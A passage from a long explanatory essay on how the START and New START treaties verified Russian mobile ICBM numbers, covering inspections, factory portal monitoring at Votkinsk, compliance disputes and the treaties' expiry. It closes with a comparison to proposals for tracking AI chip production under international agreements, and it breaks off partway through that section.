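The right to displays under the INF Treaty ended three years after that treaty took effect, or when START took effect if that came sooner. The three years ran out on 1 June 1991, but START did not take effect until 5 December 1994, so the United States had no right to displays under either treaty for three and a half years. The INF negotiators in 1987 presumably expected START to take effect sooner.

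### Displays in a crisis

A display revealed little that would help an attacker. The United States already knew where the restricted areas were and could have aimed at them whether or not the launchers were in their shelters. The launchers in the field, which were the hardest to attack, stayed hidden. Once the display ended, the displayed launchers could leave the restricted areas too.

The main danger was that a display kept launchers at a known place for at least six hours. One request could keep as many as 36 launchers there from a force of 360. An attack on those 36 would still have left Russia with 324, so a single display gave the United States little reason to strike.

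Several displays at once could have been more dangerous than one. The INF Treaty allowed displays at only one base at a time, but START's Article XII had no such rule. In principle, the United States could have made all seven requests at once and kept as many as 252 launchers at their bases.

In a crisis, seven requests at once would have looked like preparation for an attack. Russia could have responded by declaring an operational dispersal, which would have let it refuse new requests, stop displays already under way and send its launchers out. This right is the main reason the displays did not have to make Russia's launchers more vulnerable.

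The other side could request displays again four days after notice that the dispersal had ended. Within 30 days of the end of the dispersal, it could also make two requests beyond its usual seven, for mobile-missile bases or air bases. The ten percent limit still applied to each request, so with 360 launchers the two requests could add as many as 72 showings. The US government read the treaty as also exempting these requests from the limit of two displays a year at each base.

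The extra displays helped make up for what the United States might have missed during the dispersal. But Russia could declare a dispersal over while its road launchers were still scattered across their deployment areas, so a display then would have shown mostly empty shelters. The United States would have learned more from a data-update inspection, because Russia would have had to recall the launchers for it.

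## How a hidden missile could have escaped the count

The monitors, inspections and displays covered places the two governments had declared. A government that wanted more mobile missiles than START allowed would have had to keep the extra ones away from those places, or stop inspectors from recognising them there. It could have held back missiles made before the monitors arrived, taken missiles out of a declared plant in parts, assembled missiles at a secret plant, or based extra missiles among its declared ones.

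### Missiles that predated the monitors

START relied on Russia's opening list to count the missiles that already existed. American inspectors could compare the list with what they found at the declared sites during baseline inspections. Under the US State Department's inspection protocol, these inspections ran from 85 to 205 days after the treaty took effect, or from late February to late June 1995.

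Baseline inspections were much more thorough than the data-update inspections that followed. The United States could carry out ten at once, each at a different site. Once an inspection of a road-mobile base began, Russia had 18 hours to bring its launchers back. The inspectors could then visit every restricted area and the maintenance facility, and stay until they had finished.

During those four months, an extra missile would have been at serious risk of discovery at a declared base but not in an unlisted warehouse, where inspectors had no right to go.

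American analysts could at least roughly check Russia's declared number of SS-25s against the factory records. Suppose the monitors had counted 300 missiles leaving Votkinsk since 1988, and Russia declared that it still had 380 and had launched or destroyed 20 (all invented figures). This would imply that 100 missiles had left the plant before the monitors came. If satellite estimates put early production at 130, the declaration might have left out 30 missiles. But the estimates were rough, so the difference could also have been an estimation error.

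Monitoring at Pavlograd was too brief for the analysts to do this for the SS-24, so that missile's count depended almost entirely on what the owners declared.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance With the Start Treaty* (1992), the public version of a much longer classified study, reports what American intelligence knew about these old stocks. The Director of Central Intelligence, who ran the CIA, told senators in June 1992 that his analysts could "neither confirm nor refute" the Soviet figures for non-deployed missiles. He thought some undeclared missiles might be in storage at sites the United States had not identified, but the analysts judged that the Soviet Union had not run a large programme to store several hundred or more.

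That limit left room for many uncounted warheads. A hidden stock of 100 SS-25s would have carried only 100 warheads, but 100 SS-24s would have carried 1,000, almost as many as START allowed on all deployed mobile missiles.

### Taking a missile out in parts

A first-stage motor was small enough to leave Votkinsk by a side road, so START relied on rules about where such motors could be. The rules were stricter for motors with an attached nozzle, the part that directs the exhaust. Such a motor is close to being a finished first stage.

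Under Article IV of the US Department of State treaty text, motors with nozzles could be only at plants that made mobile missiles and at sites that tested the motors. Each side had to name all the permitted sites in the treaty's data base. Article V also banned taking a first-stage motor with its nozzle attached out of a missile plant, except as part of one of the following:

- a complete missile
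- a complete first stage, for a type of missile that normally travelled in stages, like the Peacekeeper
- a complete first stage on its way to an exhibition, where one side let the other check a missile's measurements

Under these rules, an SS-25 motor had one normal legal route. It arrived at Votkinsk without a nozzle, workers attached one there, and it left inside a missile that the monitors counted.

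A motor without a nozzle could still travel legally between the permitted sites. If a satellite had photographed one on a railway wagon, analysts could not have known whether it was going to Votkinsk or to a secret workshop.

American negotiators had tried to deal with this by asking for resident monitors at the plants that made solid-fuel motors, and for an account of every motor. Each missile needs one first-stage motor, so the United States could then have checked that

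motors made = motors in missiles + motors in storage + motors used up or destroyed

If the right-hand side had come out too low, the Americans would have known that some motors were missing, even without finding them. The check would still have missed any motors that left the plants before monitoring began.

Soviet negotiators refused, and the United States gave up the demand in return for concessions on its B-1 and B-2 bombers, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee. Linton Brooks, the chief American negotiator, admitted to the committee in July 1992 that, compared with the earlier American proposal, the final treaty gave less confidence that nobody was making or storing extra missiles and motors at undeclared sites. The committee declined to judge the trade, but it thought that monitoring the motor plants might have greatly improved American confidence.

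### Assembly at a secret plant

START checked for secret assembly through suspect-site inspections. Inspectors could visit only sites on an agreed list, not any building they found suspicious. The US government commentary, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, describes these as places that seemed capable of secret assembly.

A government had to add a plant to the list if the plant had no resident monitors and began making long-range missiles at least as large as that country's mobile ICBMs. The government also had to add any plant where continuous monitoring had ended, as it did at Pavlograd. Both rules covered plants with the space and equipment to assemble a mobile missile.

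The governments could also agree to take a site off the list, as they did with one at Bershet', according to the Department of Defense. The United States had listed sites too, and the State Department's *START Treaty JCIC Joint Statements* include a 1997 agreement to change the boundary of one in Sacramento.

These inspections could begin in May 1995. An American inspection would have gone like this:

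1. The United States gave Russia at least 16 hours' notice that a team was coming, without naming the site or the type of inspection.
2. The team leader named both between 4 and 24 hours after the team's scheduled arrival in Russia.
3. Within an hour, the plant had to stop any vehicle or container that could hold a mobile missile, its first stage or its first-stage motor from leaving.
4. Up to ten inspectors could then search the whole site for 24 hours, or 32 if the escort agreed. They could also patrol the perimeter and watch the exits.

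The size threshold was based on the missile's first stage, not its canister, so inspectors could open containers small enough to have left Votkinsk by a side road. But each side could carry out only one suspect-site inspection at a time, and no more than two a year at any one site.

A government might also have hidden a missile at a base or depot that it had declared closed. START allowed three inspections a year of such places, with no more than two at any one of them.

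If American satellites had spotted suspicious work at an unlisted site, the United States could have raised it in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission. According to the government commentary, one possible outcome was a special access visit. Russia would have had to agree to the visit, and workers could have emptied the building during the talks.

The main obstacles to a secret plant were practical. The plant would have needed motors from a declared plant, skilled workers who kept quiet, and large deliveries that satellites did not detect. If the United States had learned of the plant from a defector or an intercepted message, it would still have had to persuade Russia to let inspectors in.

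### Undeclared missiles at a declared base

An illegal missile at a declared base would have had trained crews, shelters and mechanics, but it would also have been within reach of inspectors, who could count the launchers and read the serial numbers. Up to ten times a year, inspectors could also choose one missile and count its warheads. If the escort said the chosen shelter or launcher held no missile, they could check that too.

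A simple calculation gives an idea of the risk. Suppose Russia has 40 restricted areas, and four of them each hold one undeclared missile. American inspectors visit eight different areas in a year, choosing them at random. With C(n, k) as the number of ways to choose k things from n, the chance that they miss all four missiles is

C(36, 8) / C(40, 8) = 36/40 × 35/39 × … × 29/33 ≈ 0.39

The chance that they reach at least one is therefore 1 − 0.39, or about 61 percent. If the missiles stayed where they were for a second year and the inspectors drew eight areas again, the chance over both years would be about 85 percent.

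This calculation makes some generous assumptions:

- The inspectors recognise an undeclared missile whenever they reach its area. If they noticed only half of those they reached, the 61 percent would fall to about 35 percent.
- The missiles are in four different areas. If Russia kept all four in one area, the chance would be 20 percent, although the limit on shelters would make four extra launchers harder to house.
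- The United States can spare eight inspections, more than half of its yearly allowance, and the limit of two a year at each base does not get in the way.
- The missiles stay where they are.

The last assumption is the least realistic. At least 20 hours passed between the first notice of a team's arrival and the moment it named a site, and until it did, Russia didn't have to keep anything at any base in place. Russia could have driven all four missiles out of their areas each time a team announced a visit, and brought them back after the team left the country.

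Moving hidden missiles out before inspectors arrived would have been a lot of trouble. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, START allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year, and Russia would not have known from the first notice which type was coming. It would have had to clear the missiles out even when the inspectors were on their way to a submarine base. Each trip would also have risked exposure by satellites or by soldiers who talked.

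A government could have avoided all of this by never bringing the missiles to a declared base. None of the 40 areas would then hold an undeclared missile, so the chance of reaching one would be

1 − C(40, 8) / C(40, 8) = 0

Visiting all 40 areas would not have helped.

### What a secret force would have needed

Missiles that never went near a declared base would have needed bases of their own. *Verifying START*, a 1990 article in *Arms Control Today*, argues that a large ICBM force needs a huge supporting system for command, deployment, maintenance and testing. It concludes that the United States would surely have detected the system needed for even a few hundred illegal warheads.

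Of these needs, crews are probably the hardest to hide. A force that is ready to fire needs people on duty at all hours. They have to come from somewhere, live somewhere and eventually leave, and they need a secure way to receive orders.

Launchers might have been easier to get than missiles. START limited launchers, but its resident monitors watched only the plants that made missiles. Russia could have reused warheads removed from eliminated missiles.

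Maintaining a hidden missile would have required heated storage, spare parts and mechanics, either at a secret site or at a declared repair shop that inspectors might visit.

Russia had to announce its missile launches, which made hidden SS-25s harder to test. But it could have tested declared SS-25s of the same age to learn how well the hidden ones were likely to work.

Unlike a force ready to fire, a few dozen spare missiles kept in canisters in a guarded warehouse would not have needed their own launchers or crews if the plan was to reload declared launchers during a war. The argument in *Verifying START* is convincing for a secret force of several hundred deployed missiles, but much less convincing for a small stockpile of spares.

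An earlier case also makes "surely" look too confident. The Heritage Foundation says that in the 1980s the Reagan administration suspected the Soviet Union of secretly deploying the SS-16, its first mobile ICBM. The United States could not settle the question with satellites and other sensors.

Russia later kept SS-25 launchers outside their restricted areas for long periods. The Heritage Foundation argues that this showed Russia could operate mobile missiles from places very unlike their normal bases. The point is fair, since a secret force would need to do the same. The US government did discover the practice, and Russia eventually let inspectors into the place where it kept the launchers. But inspectors could notice that these launchers were missing from their base only because they had been declared.

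### The judgements of 1992

The US Senate had to consider these risks before it could consent to ratification. The Senate Intelligence Committee had followed the negotiations for nine years. Its staff reviewed several hundred documents, including the intelligence agencies' estimate of how well they could monitor the treaty. The committee held two closed hearings in July 1992 and voted unanimously that September to issue its report.

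| What American intelligence had to monitor | Judgement in 1992 |
|---|---|
| Number of deployed silo missiles, submarine missiles and bombers | Virtual certainty |
| Number of deployed road-mobile and rail-mobile missiles | Adequate |
| Conversion or elimination of launchers and bombers | High confidence |
| Non-deployed mobile missiles | Questionable |

The committee thought the agencies could monitor most of the treaty well. But it agreed with the Director of Central Intelligence that secret production and deployment of mobile missiles was a particularly worrying possibility, and it wanted American intelligence to keep treating the search for hidden missiles as an important task. It also expected shrinking budgets to cause difficulties for some intelligence programmes.

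The administration of President George H. W. Bush told the committee that the treaty as a whole was "effectively verifiable". It was confident partly because the Director of Central Intelligence strongly doubted that the Soviet Union's successor states could cheat in sophisticated ways in the near term. Their economies were in trouble, their military leaders had lost influence, their newspapers and parliaments had started asking questions, and supply chains that had once run through a single country now crossed borders.

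The committee found this persuasive, but acknowledged how much its verdict depended on it. It wrote that the same monitoring gaps would have caused much more concern if the Soviet Union had still been united and aggressive. Evidence about Russia's biological weapons programme also worried the committee, because it suggested that the military might be able to continue a banned activity against the wishes of civilian leaders, or with the help of some of them.

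The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, also supported the administration's view. They considered the cheating scenarios militarily unimportant and saw little reason for Russia to attempt them. When the committee asked how many hidden missiles would matter, the Joint Chiefs declined to give a number. The committee would have preferred them to set one before seeing the agencies' scenarios, because officials who choose the threshold afterwards can set it just above the number of missiles the agencies could miss. The committee also pointed out that governments sometimes break treaties for reasons that make little military sense to an outsider.

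Critics of arms control put more weight on the Soviet record. In *Arms Control*, his testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Kosminsky (1992) accused Moscow of deliberately misleading American negotiators about the size of its new missiles during the first SALT talks. He said Moscow then deployed the missiles knowing that this went against the American understanding of the agreement.

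An older complaint was that verification favoured the more secretive side. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued in 1987 that Moscow could learn whether the United States was complying by following the American press and congressional hearings, while Washington had no such sources in the Soviet Union. This was less true by 1992, since Russia now had a livelier press and parliament, but nobody could know whether that would last for the 15 years the treaty was due to run.

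The administration did not deny that the Soviet Union had violated or exploited earlier agreements, but it expected the new governments to behave differently. Monitoring could not settle the disagreement about the old stockpile, so both the administration and its critics had to rely on predictions about Russian behaviour.

### "Effective" verification

American officials had never promised to catch every violation. The Congressional Research Service (1982) explained that specialists avoided the word "verifiability" because it implied a certainty nobody could reach. They instead asked whether verification was "adequate" and rated their confidence on a five-step scale from high to very low.

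The administration used the phrase "effective verification" for START. The Congressional Research Service defines this as confidence that the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the threat. A treaty can meet this standard even if some violations go unnoticed, as long as they are too small to be militarily significant. The Service also describes the final decision about compliance as a political judgement, because the evidence will almost always be incomplete.

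START probably met the standard for mobile missiles deployed in large numbers. To build a secret force of several hundred, Russia would have had to get motors past the location rules, run an assembly plant, obtain launchers and keep thousands of people quiet, probably for years. The United States could have noticed any of these steps, and would have had time to respond before the force was large enough to matter. Even the Heritage Foundation, in 2010, described START's measures as a way to gain some confidence that cheating under a limit of 6,000 warheads would not be significant.

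The system could easily have missed a few hidden missiles. It would still have met the standard, because a few extra warheads would not have changed what either side could do in a war.

The difficult case is a stock of perhaps 50 to 200 old missiles in storage. The intelligence agencies could not rule this out, and they might have had little warning before Russia brought the missiles out, because the slow, visible work of building them was already done. Whether START was effectively verifiable in this case depended on how many hidden missiles would have mattered. Fifty SS-24s would have carried 500 warheads. If the Joint Chiefs had called that number significant, the administration would have struggled to claim it could detect such a violation in time.

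## What the system achieved, and what New START dropped

The United States does not appear to have reported finding any undeclared Russian mobile missiles during START's 15 years. It did complain several times about how Russia handled its declared missiles, and some of those complaints were ten years old by 2005.

Public figures for the system's routine work are scarce. *The Washington Times* (2009) wrote only that Russia had built "dozens" of missiles since START monitoring began at Votkinsk. Other figures suggest this is about right. The Congressional Research Service put Russian production in the treaty's last years at six or seven missiles a year, down from dozens a year in the 1980s. The website *Russian strategic nuclear forces* reported in March 2009 that Russia had 65 Topol-Ms, which the Americans called SS-27s.

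START's quotas would have allowed the United States about 400 short-notice inspections between mid-1995 and the end of 2009. It is unclear how many the United States carried out.

### The disputes over mobile missiles

The U.S. State Department (2005) complained in its compliance report that Russia had kept some SS-25 launchers outside their restricted areas, had not properly declared certain road-mobile launchers, and had stopped inspectors from measuring some canisters. It also said that inspectors had been unable to confirm that some missiles carried no more warheads than START attributed to them.

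The dispute over restricted areas ended first. Russia let inspectors into the place where it had kept the SS-25 launchers, and by 2005 the State Department considered the matter resolved.

The canisters belonged to rail-mobile SS-24s. Russia's refusal made it harder for inspectors to confirm the missile type but did not affect the count. No settlement of this dispute appears to be public.

The warhead dispute took longer to resolve. START counted an SS-25 as carrying one warhead, and inspectors could check by looking at the front of a missile for 15 minutes. Russia was allowed to cover the front to protect design secrets, but a roomy cover could have hidden a second warhead. The U.S. Department of Defense's *JCIC Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of SS-25 ICBMs* (2007) describes the solution. In February 2006, Russia demonstrated its cover to American inspectors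 at the Vypolzovo missile base, and both sides recorded the measurements. The assembled cover was 229 centimetres long, and the smallest opening in its rear ring was 87 centimetres across.

At later inspections, the Americans would check that Russia was using the same kind of cover in the same way:

1. Russian staff threaded a wire through every part of the rear ring so that nobody could take it apart, and the inspectors sealed the ends.
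2. The inspectors measured the cover twice and compared the averages with the 2006 figures. They accepted differences of up to 5 percent.
3. Russian staff tied a cord to the ring and left the ends hanging outside the cover. The inspectors sealed the ends, so they could see during the 15 minutes that this was the ring they had measured.
4. After the viewing, the inspectors checked that all the seals were intact.

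If everything matched, the inspection report stated that the number of warheads had been "indirectly confirmed". The inspectors had seen no warheads, but they had good reason to think there was no room for an extra one. The United States presented this solution in May 2007, only two and a half years before START expired.

The complaint about undeclared launchers came closest to revealing a hidden weapon. The State Department's complaint was about launchers, although The Washington Times (2010) described it as a failure to account for road-mobile ICBMs, which suggests that missiles were missing. Russia could have declared a launcher late or incorrectly without hiding any missile. This was probably the same dispute as one over the movement of SS-27 launchers, which American officials later described as resolved.

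### The final verdict

In July 2010, seven months after START expired, the State Department found that Russia had complied with the treaty's central limits for the full 15 years (Collina and Crail 2010, *Russia Complied With START, State Dept. Says*). Some disputes were still open when the treaty ended. The Moscow Times' *US Says START Spats Didn't Include Cheating* reports that the two governments had agreed to keep them confidential. Rose Gottemoeller, the American official responsible for verification, called the disputes minor and technical.

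Gottemoeller also said that neither side had ever accused the other of violating START. This is hard to reconcile with the 2005 report, which the Heritage Foundation quotes as finding that Russia's basing of the SS-25 launchers "violated" Article VI of the treaty. She may have meant that neither government had made a formal accusation, or that neither had accused the other of trying to undermine the treaty. She argued more broadly that cheating requires intent, and the published complaints contain little sign of a plan to exceed the limits.

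Russia replied in August 2010 with its own complaints, including two that did not involve mobile missiles. One was about five missile silos in California that the United States had converted for missile defence interceptors, and the other was about B-1 bombers that Russia thought the United States could convert back to nuclear missions.

### What the lack of a discovery proved

The count at Votkinsk gave the United States direct evidence of compliance for new missiles. Evidence from the bases was weaker because inspectors saw only a sample of the launchers. For missiles built before the monitors arrived, the main evidence was that nobody had found an undeclared one.

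How much that fact was worth depended on how likely the system was to find such a missile. Let *p* be the probability an analyst gave to a hidden stockpile in 1994, and *d* the chance that 15 years of monitoring would have exposed it if it existed. After 15 years without a discovery, the probability should have fallen to

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If *p* was 20 percent and *d* was 90 percent, the answer is about 2 percent, and the analyst had little left to worry about. If *d* was only 10 percent, the answer is about 18 percent, barely below the original 20. A guarded warehouse that inspectors had no right to enter was probably closer to the second case, though defectors and intercepted messages might have raised *d*.

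A better reason to worry less about any missiles Russia had hidden before START was their age. The Congressional Research Service points out that by 2010 they would have been ageing and probably poorly maintained. An SS-25 that left Votkinsk before the first monitors arrived in July 1988 would have been at least 21 years old when the monitors left. A hidden SS-24 could have been younger, because the Americans did not begin monitoring Pavlograd until 1995.

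### Why the Americans left Votkinsk

American monitors left Votkinsk on 4 December 2009, the day before START expired, as Russia had wanted. A source close to the negotiations told RIA Novosti (*Russia opposes monitoring of missile plants under new deal with U.S*, 2009) that Russia had not monitored similar American plants since 2001 and that other arms control measures were available. According to AFP (2009), experts said Moscow saw the monitoring rules as one-sided concessions that a weak Soviet Union had made at the end of the Cold War.

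The complaint about one-sidedness was fair for the previous eight years, when only Russia was still making new long-range missiles. Russia also had a practical reason to want the monitors out. The head of its missile forces had said Russia would start assembling and deploying a new missile, the RS-24, once START expired. Without monitors at the gate, the United States would have no independent count of the new missiles.

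The United States had already weakened its position in late 2008, when the administration of President George W. Bush proposed a successor treaty that did not include monitoring at Votkinsk. Arms Control Wonk's *Revisiting Votkinsk* (2009) quotes an American official saying that the proposal would limit warheads instead of missile launchers. Paula DeSutter, who had been responsible for verification under Bush, told The Washington Times that a treaty without limits on missiles did not require counting every missile Russia made.

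Her reasoning was consistent, but it no longer applied once President Barack Obama's administration decided to limit missiles as well as warheads. Congressional officials said the new administration felt stuck with a deal its predecessor had made. DeSutter replied that it had been only a proposal, not a deal, and that Obama's negotiators could have added Votkinsk. Daryl Kimball, the head of the Arms Control Association, thought they could not have reopened the matter.

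Accounts also differ on how hard the Obama administration tried to keep the monitoring. The Washington Times reported on 1 December 2009 that the administration had decided not to seek an agreement that would let the monitors stay. Three days later RIA Novosti wrote that Washington was still insisting on monitoring, and the Union of Concerned Scientists later wrote that Russia had rejected American efforts to restore it. All three may be partly right. The two governments had signed papers on 20 October that settled how the existing mission would end, but American negotiators may still have been trying to include monitoring in the next treaty.

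Cost probably made the loss of monitoring at Votkinsk easier to accept. The Congressional Research Service says both countries wanted cheaper and simpler verification, though it does not single out Votkinsk. If the plant made six or seven missiles a year, a team of up to 30 people would have seen a new one about every eight weeks.

### What changed under New START

Obama and President Dmitry Medvedev signed New START on 8 April 2010, and it took effect on 5 February 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two governments had failed to agree on temporary verification measures, so neither START nor New START was in force for 14 months.

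The Congressional Research Service, the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Heritage Foundation describe these changes to the rules for mobile missiles:

| | START | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles leaving the factory | Resident monitors counted them | Russia gave notice at least 48 hours before they left |
| Serial numbers | Mobile ICBMs and the Peacekeeper | All ICBMs, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers |
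| Separate limits on mobile ICBMs | Yes | No; they counted toward the overall limits |
| Notice of exercise dispersals | At the start and the end | None |
| Inspections after exercises | Yes | None |
| Displays in the open | Up to seven requests a year | None |
| Suspect-site inspections | Yes | None |
| Other short-notice inspections | Up to 28 a year, including any suspect-site inspections | Up to 18 a year |
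| Destruction of a mobile missile | Inspectors could watch | Twice a year, inspectors could view the debris from half the destroyed first stages |

The 48-hour notice gave the United States time to point a satellite at Votkinsk before a missile left, and a photograph could then support Russia's declaration. If a satellite had by chance photographed a missile leaving without notice, that would have been evidence of a violation, but analysts would again have had to pick out the missile from the plant's other traffic.

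Extending serial numbers to silo and submarine missiles was an improvement because it gave inspectors a number to check at every kind of missile base. The two governments also had to update the list when a missile moved. But without monitors at the Votkinsk gate, American inspectors could not see a new missile's number until they inspected a base or storage site, perhaps years after the missile left the factory.

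New START dropped the exercise rules, which removed a check on launchers returning to base. Critics worried that extra missiles could now return with the declared ones. Russia would still have risked an ordinary inspection finding them later.

The cut from 28 inspections to 18 was smaller than it looks. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, ten of the 18 each combined two START inspections, one to check the declared data and one to count warheads. American inspectors also had fewer sites to cover, about 35 in Russia compared with around 70 across the former Soviet Union under START. They could reach about half of the Russian sites in a year if they never repeated a site, compared with 40 percent under START. Neither change helped them inspect sites that Russia had not declared.

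### The argument over the lost count

The Heritage Foundation argued that New START had replaced an exact count of new mobile missiles with information supplied by the inspected country. It said Russia's notices would be accurate when Russia had nothing to hide, but a cheater would not report a missile it meant to keep secret. Heritage also asked why START had needed monitors, displays and suspect-site inspections if data exchanges, ordinary inspections and satellites were enough.

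The government answered that circumstances had changed. Under Secretary of State Ellen Tauscher said that the United States had learned a great deal from START and that the new measures would give it everything it needed. According to the Congressional Research Service, the reasoning was that by 2010 American analysts had 15 years of records, and Russia was making far fewer missiles than the Soviet Union had. Thielmann (2010) likewise argued in *New START Verification* that more focused methods would provide the same high confidence as before.

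Some of the critics' warnings were exaggerated. One Republican Senate aide said that without monitoring, Russia could deploy hundreds of missiles. At seven a year, Russia would have needed more than 28 years to build even 200. Heritage wrote that all of Russia could become a missile base, because New START set no limit on a base's size. But the Union of Concerned Scientists noted that mobile missiles still had to be located at bases, where inspectors could verify them.

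The critics had a better argument, which was that the same amount of cheating matters more under a lower limit. Suppose Russia had secretly built seven extra missiles a year for ten years, each with four warheads. The 280 extra warheads would have been less than 5 percent of START's limit of 6,000, but 18 percent of New START's limit of 1,550. However, Russia would still have had to hide all 70 missiles.

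The supporters were probably right about Russia's force in 2010. Their case was weaker for later years, because old records could not show how many missiles Votkinsk would make. The United States had been able to confirm that production was low because it had monitors at the gate. After the monitors left, American analysts would have had to learn of any increase from Russian notices, inspections and intelligence.

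The Senate approved New START on 22 December 2010 by 71 votes to 26. According to the U.S. State Department (2025), one condition was that the president report to the Senate every year and certify that Russia was complying.

### Suspension and expiry

New START worked as planned at first. In its first 11 months, the two governments exchanged more than 1,700 notifications. American teams carried out 16 inspections in Russia, and Russian teams carried out 17 in the United States.

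Inspections had broken down by early 2023. According to NTI's *New START Treaty*, the State Department announced on 31 January 2023 that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing American inspections. Three weeks later, President Vladimir Putin said that Russia would suspend its participation. There was no agreed procedure for ending this suspension, as there had been for an operational dispersal under START.

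New START expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention reports of an informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they discussed a new agreement. Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's limits for a year if the United States did the same, according to Mamrov (2026), in *Гатилов*, a Russian report on an interview with one of the country's diplomats.

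On 5 August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington had shown no interest in the offer because it wanted a better agreement that included China. A source told the newspaper that the two governments were not holding talks. In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said that negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

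On 19 November, Putin, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement contained no steps toward limits on nuclear weapons. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that they set no timetable. In early December 2026, therefore, no treaty limited Russian and American nuclear forces, and neither country had a right to inspect the other's missiles.

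### Votkinsk without monitors

Outsiders can still learn a lot about the plant. The Kyiv Independent's 2025 investigation *How Russia prepares its strategic missile plant for 'eternal war'* used satellite images, contracts, customs records and Russian television footage. One site at the plant was bare ground in 2023 and had a new workshop by 2024. The plant's director said it had hired 2,500 people in the first two and a half years of the full-scale war in Ukraine, and the workforce had passed 12,000. The reporters also found more than ten contracts from 2023, worth over $11 million in total, for imported machine tools, most of them from China.

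They could not find out how many intercontinental missiles the plant was making. The closest evidence they found was a 2022 order worth more than $13 million for parts of the Bulava, a submarine-launched missile.

The new workshop and machines do not settle the question, because Votkinsk also makes the Iskander-M, a short-range missile that Russia fires at Ukraine. A Ukrainian military analyst told the reporters that the plant could use the new machines for any of its missiles. Most of the growth seems to have gone into Iskanders. The Kyiv Independent cites an estimate by RUSI, a British research institute, that Iskander production rose from 250 in 2023 to 700 in 2024. In October 2026 the Ukrainian outlet NV quoted Ukrainian military intelligence saying that Russia was making up to 65 a month, or about 780 a year. It gave no figure for intercontinental missiles.

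Both Iskander estimates come from outside Russia, and Ukrainian intelligence is not a neutral source. But Ukraine sees many Iskanders when Russia fires them, which gives analysts a rough check on the estimates. They have no similar check for an intercontinental missile that leaves the factory in a canister and stays in it.

START's monitors could easily have told Iskanders from large missiles, because an Iskander is far too small to meet the size threshold at the gate. They would have known little about the new machines or the workforce, but they would have known how many large missiles left the plant. American intelligence agencies presumably know more than journalists do, but they too have to estimate that number now that monitors no longer count it.

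War has made the estimates harder still. NV reports that Ukrainian cruise missiles hit Votkinsk on 21 February 2026, destroying a workshop that stamped and coated metal parts and damaging two others. Analysts can see the damage, but without knowing the plant's stocks of finished parts, they cannot easily tell how many fewer intercontinental missiles Russia can build as a result. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Is Building a Massive Site for Missile Components Deep in Siberia* describes plans for another site, worth more than $750 million. That site would make components rather than assemble missiles, but if Russia ever began final assembly outside Votkinsk too, monitors would have to watch more than one gate.

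The United States has an independent count of the complete mobile missiles that left Votkinsk between 1988 and 2009. For most of 2011 to 2023, it has Russia's own notices, which inspectors could partly check at bases. For the years since, it has only intelligence estimates. If the two countries agreed on new limits and American monitors returned, the monitors could count new missiles from that day on, but they would again have to start with a Russian list of existing missiles that they could not fully check.

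## Counting AI chips as they leave the factory

The monitors at the Votkinsk gate gave the United States its best evidence about new Russian missiles. Several proposals for international agreements on AI would likewise start at the factories that make AI chips.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals and divides verification into three jobs: finding the chips that already exist, ensuring every new chip goes to a monitored site, and checking how people use the chips there. If monitors track every new chip from the factory, governments need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. Otherwise, a cheating country can keep adding to its hidden stock, and governments have to keep searching. Six of the eight proposals would track production, three would send inspectors into the factories, and two would cap yearly output.

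Chips are easier to count because few companies can make the parts of an AI chip. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares these companies with the makers of sensitive nuclear equipment. Each type of equipment that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

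### What the proposals would require

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) was an early attempt to apply the experience of START and other nuclear agreements to AI. Baker concluded that the foreseeable problems with AI chips would be no harder than those nuclear negotiators had already managed, provided that governments prepared. They would need to develop ways to inspect hardware without revealing its owners' secrets, and to set up a limited system early and expand it later. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

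The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI smarter than humans, has gone as far as drafting a treaty. It appears in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Article VI deals with production:

- An international technical body would coordinate monitoring at every stage, from making the processor and memory to testing, packaging and assembly. Monitors would track each new chip until workers installed it at a declared site.
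- Any plant that monitors could not adequately track would have to stop making AI chips.
- The treaty's governing council, initially the United States and China, could limit yearly production to reduce the risk of breakout, as START did by capping spare missiles.
- Nobody could transfer chip-making machines to another country without the council's unanimous approval.

Scher and colleagues cite the INF Treaty's factory monitoring as a precedent, but acknowledge that chips are harder to monitor because nobody can tell from the outside what a chip does. They leave the exact monitoring methods to an annex that nobody has written, whereas START's annexes specified even the spacing of cameras along the fence.

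*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier MIRI report (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), suggests some of the methods. Companies would register their production sites and document every transfer of chips and components. Inspectors would audit stocks, interview employees and install cameras inside the plants. The report also cites START's portal monitoring, but as a model for data centres rather than factories.

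Belfield proposes starting more modestly, with a unique number for each advanced chip and a registry of owners. Documented transfers and random audits would follow, and security features inside the chips would come later. Countries would have a reason to join because only members in good standing could import the chips.

### Where to put the gate

Making an AI chip takes several factories. A fabrication plant, or fab, prints circuits on round silicon wafers, which workers cut into small rectangles called dies. A packaging plant joins one or more logic dies, which do the calculations, to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed them data quickly. People usually call the finished package an AI chip. Another factory mounts the packages on boards and builds the boards into servers.

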